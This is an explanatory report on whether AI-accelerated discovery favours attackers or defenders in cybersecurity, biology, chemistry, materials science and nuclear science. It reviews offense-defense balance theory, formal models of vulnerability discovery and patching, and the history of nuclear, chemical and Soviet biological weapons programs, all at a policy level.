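# Which scientific fields favor attackers, and which favor defenders, when AI automates discovery

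## What it means for a scientific field to favor attack or defense

AI systems now speed up research in biology, chemistry, materials science, nuclear science and cybersecurity. Much of what they help discover can be used both to protect people and to harm them. Whether faster discovery mainly helps defenders or attackers varies by field, partly because some discoveries take much longer than others to become useful.

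When someone finds a vulnerability in software, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, a programmer can often write a patch (a change that removes the flaw) soon afterwards. In a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency contest, AI found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

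Medicine is slower. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026), which uses generative AI to develop drugs, announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Phase 3 is the large test that usually comes before regulators decide on a drug. According to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the trial will run for 52 weeks with 320 patients, and the company expects first results by December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030. On that timetable, approval would come about four years after the first Phase 3 dose, however quickly AI found the drug.

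### An idea from the study of war

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a given goal against that defender. The first scholars to use the idea asked how easily one state could defeat another's army and take its land. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the founding work. Jervis compared the returns on spending for attack and for defense, and also considered how much a state gains by moving first. Most later writers have kept only the comparison of spending. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

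The security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones gave an example with round numbers. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. The higher the first number, the better for the defender. If $500,000 were enough against the same $1 million, the balance would be 1:2 and attacking would be the cheaper business. (A fixed ratio also implies that $6 million is just enough against $2 million, an assumption that Garfinkel and Dafoe drop in their own formulas.)

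Defense has usually had the advantage in land warfare. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times as large as the force it attacks. Many people believe that offense has the advantage in cyberattacks, though Lohn finds no consensus on this.

Political scientists have argued about the offense-defense balance for decades. Critics object that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, that governments misjudge the balance, and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring it. Other scholars tested the theory's main prediction, that wars are more likely when attack is easy, and concluded that it failed. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive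 but advised scholars to stop looking for a single balance, arguing that there are different balances for the whole world, for a region and for a pair of states.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the usual view that states are worse off the more the balance favors attack. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, but their welfare follows a U shape as the balance shifts toward attack, so a middling balance can be worse for them than a strongly offensive one.

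Most of this dispute is about whether the offense-defense balance explains wars. Comparing scientific fields requires only a way to assess how hard attack is relative to defense, and whether AI is changing that.

### Whose balance, and for what goal

Lynn-Jones's advice matters even more outside war. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that a balance holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, someone attacking a hospital's computers might want to steal one patient's file, shut the hospital down for a day or shut down every hospital in the country. Each goal takes a different amount of effort, which also depends on who the attacker is.

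Whether attackers or defenders appear to have the advantage can depend on how success is scored. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems against live opponents. When the paper scored the same defenders on stricter goals, which included keeping their services running, the difference between their success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in was no longer statistically significant. This result applies to contests under shared rules, and real attackers and defenders seldom start on equal terms.

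The choice of defender matters at least as much. The largest technology companies cannot run their business without good security, but many other organizations spend little on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever theory predicts about two sides that both invest. The defender can also be someone other than the target. Lohn notes that a target may get antivirus software from one company, protection against floods of traffic from another, and patches from the developers of the software it runs. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender. They add that the same AI system can favor attack in one domain and defense in another.

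Even when the goal and the actors are fixed, spending is hard to count. Lohn reports that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million. Exact ratios like 3:1 are therefore mostly an aid to thinking, and most evidence about real fields can show at best which side is favored. The ratio also doesn't measure how bad a successful attack would be. An attack that is hard to carry out but could kill very many people may deserve more attention than an easy one that makes a company lose a week's work.

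### Level and shift

People who ask whether AI favors attackers often confuse the level of the balance between attack and defense with the shift in it. The level is which side has the easier task now, and the shift is which side AI helps more, compared with now. Lohn separates the two, leaves open the old dispute about the level in cybersecurity, and asks only about the shift.

A field can favor attackers even as AI shifts it toward defenders, or the reverse. Suppose an attacker needs $1 million to break into an organization that spends $2 million on protection, a ratio of 1:2 in the attacker's favor. Suppose AI then makes each dollar of defense twice as effective and each dollar of attack one and a half times as effective. The organization's $2 million now protects it as well as $4 million did before. Overcoming that would have taken $2 million without AI, and takes about $1.33 million with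 it. The ratio is now 2:3, so attack still costs less than defense, but the field has moved toward defenders.

A field can also favor defenders while shifting toward attackers. For example, a kind of weapon may be so hard to make that almost nobody succeeds, but AI may make it somewhat easier without helping defenders as much. Someone who looked only at the level would find this reassuring, and someone who looked only at the shift might overestimate the danger.

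AI can also push in different directions within one field. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the environment where the conflict takes place, can watch their own networks, and can recover from damage. He considered how AI might change each of these, along with 48 further claims about the character of cyber conflict, and ended with 44 separate effects and no single answer for the field. He calls these evaluations preliminary. For policy, the shift in the balance is often more useful to know than the current balance, because new research can still influence the shift. Lohn thinks the goal remains to push the balance toward defense, whoever is ahead.

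### From discovery to use

Dual-use research produces results that can be used to protect or to harm. Cybersecurity research is almost unavoidably dual-use, because an AI system that finds flaws for a program's maintainers could find the same flaws for an attacker. Dual-use research is also common in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that some AI capabilities that could be misused to develop biological weapons are also useful for medical research, which makes it hard to restrict the misuse without hampering the research.

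Attackers and defenders can often make the same discovery, such as a software flaw, a molecule or a material with a useful property. Much then depends on deployment, the work each must do to turn the discovery into harm or protection. A medicine must go through trials, approval, manufacture and distribution. A patch needs only testing and installation, though these can be slow too, and *Cybersecurity AI* mentions hospitals as a sector with slow patch cycles. Such delays have become more dangerous because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the window for dealing with a flaw once it is public has shrunk to days in some cases.

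Attackers skip some of this work because they do not need a regulator's approval and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. Bengio and colleagues write that defenders in critical sectors adopt AI tools slowly because they need reliable tools and have no standard ways to check their quality. But an attacker who wants a physical weapon also has to deploy something. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that, even with AI, novices still face serious material barriers to producing biological and chemical weapons.

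A step of this kind can be a bottleneck, meaning that it limits how fast or how well the whole task can be done, even if the other steps improve. If finding a promising drug takes two years of a ten-year project, an AI system that finds it overnight shortens the project by a fifth, and an even faster AI would save almost no more time. The same applies to weapons. Faster discovery therefore helps most the side for which discovery was the bottleneck. In many fields, which side that is, and how much it benefits, varies from one kind of attack to another.

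One possible bottleneck is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Laboratory work requires a great deal of it, which has long been a reason to think that access to publications alone does not make a person dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Experiments are needed to measure how much that improves people's hands-on work.

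### Three kinds of attacker

Different kinds of attackers face different limits. Lohn uses six categories: states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. To compare fields, it is enough to distinguish individuals, organized groups and states.

Individuals have little money and usually little specialist skill, though an insider with a password can do great damage without much of either. Organized groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organizations, can buy equipment and recruit people. In cybersecurity, some of them are large and skilled. States have laboratories, trained staff, time and secrecy, so a lack of knowledge stops them less often. They also have more to lose from retaliation, and some respond to diplomatic pressure. These categories overlap, since some governments shelter criminal hackers and some state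 hackers commit crimes on the side.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly let novices do what they could not do before or mainly make experts more efficient. If novices gain most, the number of possible attackers grows, whereas if experts gain most, the number stays about the same but each attacker can do more.

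### What each side wants from the five fields

In biology, defenders want to learn of outbreaks earlier and have vaccines and treatments sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds two more goals, faster validation of new protective technologies and privileged access to the most capable AI models. An attacker would want a disease agent that does more harm than existing defenses can handle.

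Defenders can use chemistry to develop medicines, antidotes, better detectors and safer substitutes for hazardous industrial chemicals. Attackers would use it to find new poisons, or ways around the controls on known ones.

Materials science is less obviously connected to attack, since most of its products are things like batteries, filters, sensors and protective equipment, which defenders can use. An attacker, most likely a state, would want better weapon components or replacements for materials it can't get because of export controls.

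Defenders want nuclear science to give them ways to detect smuggled material, verify treaties and run reactors safely. An attacker without nuclear weapons would want an easier way to get them, and one with them might want to find and destroy a rival's weapons.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both want to find the same flaws first. Defenders want to patch them everywhere, while attackers want a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

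### Where the evidence is good

No single kind of evidence covers all five fields. Formal models fit cybersecurity best, because the search for flaws is easy to model as the attacker's budget against the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe based one of their two main models on this search. The history of weapons programs covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but mostly those held by states, and before AI could help anyone.

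Controlled trials of uplift come mainly from biology. Laws and treaties restrict these trials, so researchers often measure how well people do harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have been studied less in this way. Medicine, chemistry and materials science have many laboratory results, but these mostly concern useful products and provide little evidence about misuse.

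Only cybersecurity has extensive field records, meaning logs of real flaws, patches and attacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that when these records show more attacks, the cause may be AI, better detection or something unrelated. Biology and cybersecurity both have expert judgment to draw on, which matters most where attacks are rare or the data are secret. Much of the evidence on AI and nuclear weapons is strategic analysis, because nobody can run an experiment on nuclear war.

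## What formal models predict when discovery becomes cheap

If AI makes discovery easier for attackers and defenders by the same amount, the effects do not necessarily cancel out. In the simplest model of the search for software flaws, easier discovery helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their paper explains why it occurs and which other kinds of attack might show it.

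### From a ratio to a function

A ratio such as 3:1 treats an attack as something that either works or fails, and assumes that spending alone decides which. To allow for luck and partial success, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is some measure of the attack's success. E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over many such attacks, and F is the rule that connects these quantities in a particular kind of conflict. In an invasion, for example, S might be the area captured, and A and D might be dollars or numbers of troops.

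Their measure of the balance, the ratio-for-success, starts from a chosen level of success, S*. It divides the defender's investment by the least that the attacker must invest to reach that level:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A higher value means an easier attack, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's scale, so his 3:1 becomes one third. The value can change with D, the defender's investment. If it rises as D grows, growth in investment favors offense, and if it falls, growth favors defense. A companion measure gives the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio between the two sides' investments.

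### Searching the same software

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of vulnerability discovery, A and D are the effort that each side puts into searching the defender's software over some period, and S is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in patching. N is the number of flaws in the software, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The model assumes that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. The result is:

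E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, which is the smaller of N (the number of flaws that exist) and A. Likewise, the defender finds min(N, D). The fraction (N − min(N, D)) / N is therefore the share of flaws the defender has missed, which is also the chance that any given flaw the attacker has found is a zero-day.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. At effort 10, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender misses 90% of all flaws, so the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. At effort 50, the attacker can expect 25. At effort 90, the expected number falls back to 9, because the attacker finds 90 flaws but the defender misses only 10%. At effort 100, there are none. An AI tool that raised both sides' effort from 10 to 50 would nearly triple the attacker's zero-days, while one that raised it from 50 to 100 would eliminate them.

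The ratio-for-success has the same shape, rising and then falling as the defender's effort grows. To get one zero-day, an attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 when the defender's is 10, 2 when it is 50, and 10 when it is 90. The defender's effort is therefore about 9, 25 and 9 times the attacker's.

When two sides search at random with little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work removes few of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that in 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that defensive searching achieves little because attackers seldom rediscover what defenders find. Their model is consistent with his conclusion at low effort, but not once the defender has found most of the existing flaws. If D is zero, the attacker keeps every flaw it finds, as happens with the poorly defended organizations in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

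The model treats better AI as more effort. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concentrates on changes of this kind because more of an existing capability is easier to reason about than a new form of force. The effects of a new form of force are hard to assess in advance because both sides work out the tactics by trial and error. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had greatly strengthened defense.

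The model gives the shape of the curve, but we don't know where we are on it. If attackers and defenders put in equal effort, the turning point comes when each side can find half of all the flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains.

### Finding without fixing

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. A small change, which is an added illustration and not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that defenders patch only a share p of the flaws they find, and that attackers can still use the others. As long as neither A nor D is larger than N, the formula becomes:

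E[S] = A × (N − pD) / N

S now counts all the flaws that the attacker has found and can use. Some are not strictly zero-days, since the maintainers know about them and have not yet fixed them. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort on each side | All found flaws patched (p = 1) | Half patched (p = 0.5) | One in ten patched (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
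| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | about 82 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

The share of discovered problems that defenders patch hardly matters at effort 10, because they have found so few, but it matters a great deal at effort 90. If they patch half or less, there is no later phase that favors them, and the attacker's total keeps rising until both sides have found everything. In that case, easier discovery leaves both sides with the same long list of known problems.

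### When both sides find the same flaws

People who search by hand have different habits and find different flaws, but automated tools may be more alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might produce more strongly correlated discoveries. They found that higher correlation favors the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. If the correlation is perfect, two sides that make equal efforts find the same flaws, and the attacker gets no zero-days at any level of effort. They thought higher correlation could conceivably offset the early advantage that easier discovery gives attackers.

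There is now some evidence that different AI tools find the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that different people using slightly different tools now send duplicate reports of the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has made the same complaint, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). However, attackers do not report the bugs they find, so nobody can directly observe how much their discoveries overlap with those of defenders.

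Correlation also helps defenders much less when repair is slow. Suppose both sides find the same 90 flaws out of 100 and the defenders patch half of them. The attacker can still use 45, compared with 49.5 if the searches were independent. Overlap also creates extra work. Torvalds objected that sorting through duplicates takes time that maintainers would otherwise spend fixing software.

### Four conditions

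Software is one case of a more general model. Garfinkel and Dafoe start from an attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could get through. Each side's investment gives it some level of coverage at each point, up to a maximum, and the outcomes at these points add up to the overall result. In an invasion, the points are places along a border. France's Maginot Line, for example, did not cover the Belgian frontier, and Germany's 1940 plan of attack depended on that gap. Cost was apparently one reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

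They show that four conditions together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has full coverage of a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender has full coverage of every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker probably has much better coverage than the defender of at least one point, and gains something there.
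- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something worthwhile if it succeeds at even one.

Gap exploitation and aggregative success explain why attackers do better at first. The other two conditions, together with aggregative success, explain why attackers later do worse. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a field that fails one might still show the pattern for another reason. In the illustration above, slow patching removes local defense superiority, because a defender can know about a flaw and still be exposed to it.

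Missile defense seems to fail on saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles alone. They borrow a standard formula for the expected number of hits:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. With two interceptors for each missile, P = 0.5 and Q = 1, a quarter of the missiles hit the ship on average, which is 5 hits from 20 missiles or 50 from 200. Doubling the number of both missiles and interceptors doubles the expected number of hits.

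Saturation would require enough interceptors around the ship to block every possible path. The paper doubts that this is feasible even with an unlimited supply, since the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another, and a real ship can store and launch only so many. It concludes that missile defense probably favors attackers more and more as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow. It finds saturation more plausible for defensive drones, which could hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, but calls it "far from certain" that drone defense will show offensive-then-defensive scaling.

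### Holes and forgeries

In informal notes on the same problem, an economist emphasizes what the defender can do with a discovery and distinguishes four cases.

If the defender can fix the vulnerabilities it finds, AI that makes searching easier for both sides helps the defender, because the vulnerabilities eventually run out. This prediction covers only the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve and omits the earlier part, in which attackers gain.

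If the defender can watch holes but not fix them, better searching helps the attacker. Each new hole spreads the defender's limited attention more thinly, while the attacker needs only one hole that nobody is watching. Someone who owns an old machine they can't update or switch off is in roughly this position.

The other two cases concern forgeries. The attacker presents an item, such as a message, a document or a product, and the defender has to decide whether it is genuine. Both have AI that can judge items imperfectly. Better AI helps the defender if the item is verifiable, meaning that a good enough test of the item itself will reveal the quality in question. A perfect test would catch every fake. For example, a buyer can check whether goods meet a standard.

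Better AI helps the attacker when the defender can examine only how an item looks, but its genuineness depends on an outside fact, such as who wrote it. The forger can run the same test and keep adjusting the item until it passes. A letter attributed to a historical figure, or an email that imitates a colleague, may look perfect and still be fake.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models an attacker who sends deceptive emails to an organization and wants one employee to click before anyone raises the alarm. When AI makes the emails as persuasive as carefully tailored ones, the chance of an undetected break-in rises from 28% to 84%. If automatic detectors then improve enough to flag a quarter of such emails, the chance falls back to 28%. Because each email risks discovery, the attacker's best number of emails falls from 26 to 9 when the emails become more persuasive,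 and to 2 when the detectors improve. The defender does not need a perfect detector, since one alarm can expose the whole campaign. The detection rate is an assumption, though, and an attacker who could run the same detector would try to lower it.

### Applying the conditions to the five fields

Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply their conditions to the five fields, and they left attacks with pathogens to future work. The following extrapolates from their model and the four cases above, and the evidence in each field may contradict it.

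Cybersecurity fits these conditions best, because a patch closes a flaw on every machine that installs it and one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. Saturation is the condition most in doubt. The maintainers of a single well-funded program might approach it, but a hospital with hundreds of old devices probably won't. Some parts of the field are also less favorable, such as those where defenders monitor systems they can't fix or judge messages by their appearance.

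In biology, local defense superiority holds for some threats, since a disease does little harm to a population that is well vaccinated against it. But discovering a threat does not protect anyone from it. Saturation looks out of reach if defenders must prepare for one disease at a time, because nobody can list every possible threat. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection, come closer to saturation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that biotechnology may greatly favor offense, so that defenders could struggle even with better AI models than the attackers. They do not model this possibility.

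Chemical defenses have a similar coverage problem. A list of controlled substances covers only what is on it, while detectors, masks and medical care can help against many substances. But a gap in chemical defenses usually does less harm than one in biological defenses, because poisoning does not spread from person to person as an infection can.

The models are less useful for materials science, where many discoveries, such as a better battery, neither create nor fix a vulnerability. Attackers and defenders compete mainly over export controls, where defenders again rely on a list of controlled items.

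In nuclear science, easier discovery should matter less if attackers lack weapons material rather than ideas. Defenders then mainly need to protect the places that hold this material. They can only monitor these sites, not eliminate the vulnerability, but monitoring is a reasonable strategy when the sites are limited in number and governments know where most of them are. Contests between states that already have nuclear weapons are a separate matter and also involve missile defense.

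### New flaws, and whether they run out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of flaws, N, stays fixed, but programmers add flaws whenever they add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged this, writing that defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run only if they could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) presents a model in which new flaws enter a hidden pool, discovery moves them to a backlog of known flaws, and a repair team with limited capacity fixes them. If discovery adds real flaws faster than the team can fix them, the backlog grows. In a simulation of 260 connected systems, making discovery up to ten times faster lengthened the backlog and caused break-ins to spread further.

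That result comes partly from the design of Faghani's model, in which only flaws in the backlog expose a system. A flaw that defenders have not yet found does no harm, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe count such flaws. So the simulation is better evidence about what happens to an overloaded repair team than about whether defenders should search less. Faghani also compared remedies in a network with a few highly connected systems and discovery eight times faster. The final risk score was 0.66 with twice the repair capacity, 0.83 with weaker links between systems and 0.62 with both.

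Another possibility is that the flaws never effectively run out. Lohn and Jackson used earlier data on how the rate of discovery falls as testing continues. For simple automated testing, they assumed the rate falls as the inverse cube of time, so at time 100 it is a millionth of what it was at time 1. For groups of people searching separately, it falls only to about 16% over the same span. In their model, automated testing can find only a limited number of flaws, and faster testing finds them sooner, perhaps before the software's release. The number that people can find has no limit, so faster testing produces a constant flow of new flaws to exploit and repair.

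Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools that only search faster help defenders, while more creative tools that keep finding new flaws may do more harm than good. If recent AI systems search more like people do, this conclusion is a reason to doubt that searches will soon stop finding new flaws. They could still stop, because a curve fitted to past searches may not hold for much more powerful ones.

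### Time and deployment

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round in which both sides invest everything at once. They suspected that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but had not studied this in depth. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw over time. Attackers who learn of a flaw attract others, while defenders must discover the flaw and then wait in a queue for a patch. The average number of attacks on a flaw stays finite only if the attacker population grows more slowly than both the discovery rate and the spare patching rate (the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive).

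In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching at 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. AI then doubles the rates of discovery and patching, as well as the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others. Growth in attackers rises to 0.55 because they still finish and leave at the same rate. Spare patching rises to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50. Because discovery is now slower than the attackers' growth, the average number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite. Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal improvements on both sides need not preserve security, and that the slower of discovery and patching decides the outcome.

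The infinite average comes from the model's mathematics, in which a few flaws stay open for very long and the number of attackers can grow forever. In a variant where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. More practically, a defender with a fixed budget does best by making its discovery rate equal to its spare patching capacity.

Defenders must write a patch and then install it, and writing it is usually quicker. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, notes that once a patch is out and the flaw is public, attackers can begin exploiting vulnerable systems while the operators of perhaps millions of them still have to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson estimated that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%, and saw only limited benefits in writing patches faster. *Will AI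 Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, CSET's one-page summary of their work, reports that if AI wrote both attack code and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without AI. Attackers would gain more because writing code is their main delay, while defenders would still have to install the patches. The delays in these calculations come from data gathered before 2022, and Lohn and Jackson call their models highly uncertain.

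### Why attackers attack

The vulnerability model takes an attacker's effort as given, but real attackers decide whether an attack is worth the cost. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) gives the attacker a payoff equal to the value of a break-in multiplied by its probability, minus the cost of AI for the attack. That AI strengthens attacks directly and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The more the defender has invested, the more there is to undermine, so moderate spending on defense can encourage the attacker to spend more. If defenses are hard enough to undermine, further spending on defense makes AI-aided attack unprofitable and the attacker stops paying for it, but if they are easy to undermine, both sides keep spending heavily.

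The conclusion depends on what attackers want. A criminal gang that stops making money will probably look for another target, but a terrorist group that values the damage itself may accept costs that no business would.

Bono also considers defenders who must protect many points at once. If a warning at one point doesn't help detection at the others, each added point dilutes the defense until it has almost no effect. If warnings carry over fully, attackers gain no advantage from a growing attack surface. But other organizations hold much of the useful information. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies will therefore spend too much on private defenses, which partly redirect attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing warnings.

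## What limited past nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs

Faster discovery helps a weapons program only if a lack of discoveries was holding it back. Five things limited past programs: knowledge, materials, skilled people, organization and motive. AI most easily supplies knowledge. It can also give some of the advice that once required an experienced colleague, and it might help a badly run group plan its work. But it can't supply controlled materials, and it has little direct effect on whether a government or terrorist group wants a weapon.

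### Nuclear weapons

Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, a year earlier than American intelligence had thought possible. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a history of why the bomb did not spread further, knowledge of how to build one soon escaped official secrecy, and most forecasters expected many countries to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that could follow.

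Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states, which together had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Asterisk's main explanation is that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that did not build them, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties, let countries show their neighbors that they were not building them. Some two dozen countries still have enough nuclear capability to build weapons if they change their minds.

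A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Asterisk calls this fissile material the limiting factor. Producing it takes specialized plants, which other governments can look for and inspectors can visit. Lumen Learning's course text *Nuclear Proliferation* describes fissile material and the technology for making it as the hardest and most expensive parts of a weapons program, and says that efforts to stop the spread of the bomb have concentrated on them since the mid-1970s.

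These controls delay a determined state but may not stop it. Iraq ran a secret program that inspectors uncovered only in the 1990s, and Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with modest means. Asterisk judges that a careful, patient cheater will probably succeed. Delay is still valuable because it gives other governments time for diplomacy, sanctions or air strikes, such as Israel's in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It also makes a bomb more expensive, which makes it easier for a government to decide against one. A terrorist group cannot build the plants, so guarding the existing material is a much stronger barrier against terrorists than against states.

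Knowledge of the physics has therefore not been the main limit for a long time, so an AI system that explains it well would not change much by itself.

### Chemical weapons

Chemistry had none of these natural barriers. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which became the basis of modern fertilizer. He also directed Germany's first large gas attack, near Ypres in April 1915, using chlorine that the country's chemical industry already produced. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agent while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War.

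Some chemical weapons came out of civilian research. Any country with a large chemical industry already had most of the knowledge, people and materials needed to make them, so motive mattered more than capability. Germany produced nerve agents during the Second World War but never used them in battle, and historians usually give fear of retaliation as one of the reasons.

Governments eventually tried to make up for the missing barriers with law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare any stocks and destroy them under inspection. They must also declare industrial sites that handle certain listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit those sites. The OPCW has 193 member states, according to Diplomat Magazine (2026).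 In 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile.

Countries can leave weapons out of their declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a nerve agent attack killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up the stockpile it declared, but inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete and could not resolve those doubts without a cooperative government. In May 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By August the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

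AI could strain the Chemical Weapons Convention by discovering toxic chemicals that are not on its lists. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including newly discovered ones. But routine declarations and inspections concentrate on the listed chemicals, and governments have to agree on any change to the lists.

### Two biological weapons programs

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program. It began in 1928, and the leadership approved a massive expansion in late 1971 (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress). A few months later the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had announced the end of its own program in 1969.

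The Soviet biological weapons program grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, and violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975. Western governments learned the details from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet leadership to close the program as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found Politburo documents proving that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure. Nobody outside Russia knows when, or whether, the program fully ended.

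The results were poor for that much money, staff and political support. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She found that the Soviet program produced several working weapons, but by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one, which had started 20 years later. The Soviet program received the most money in its last two decades, but failed to produce the new generation of weapons that money was meant to create.

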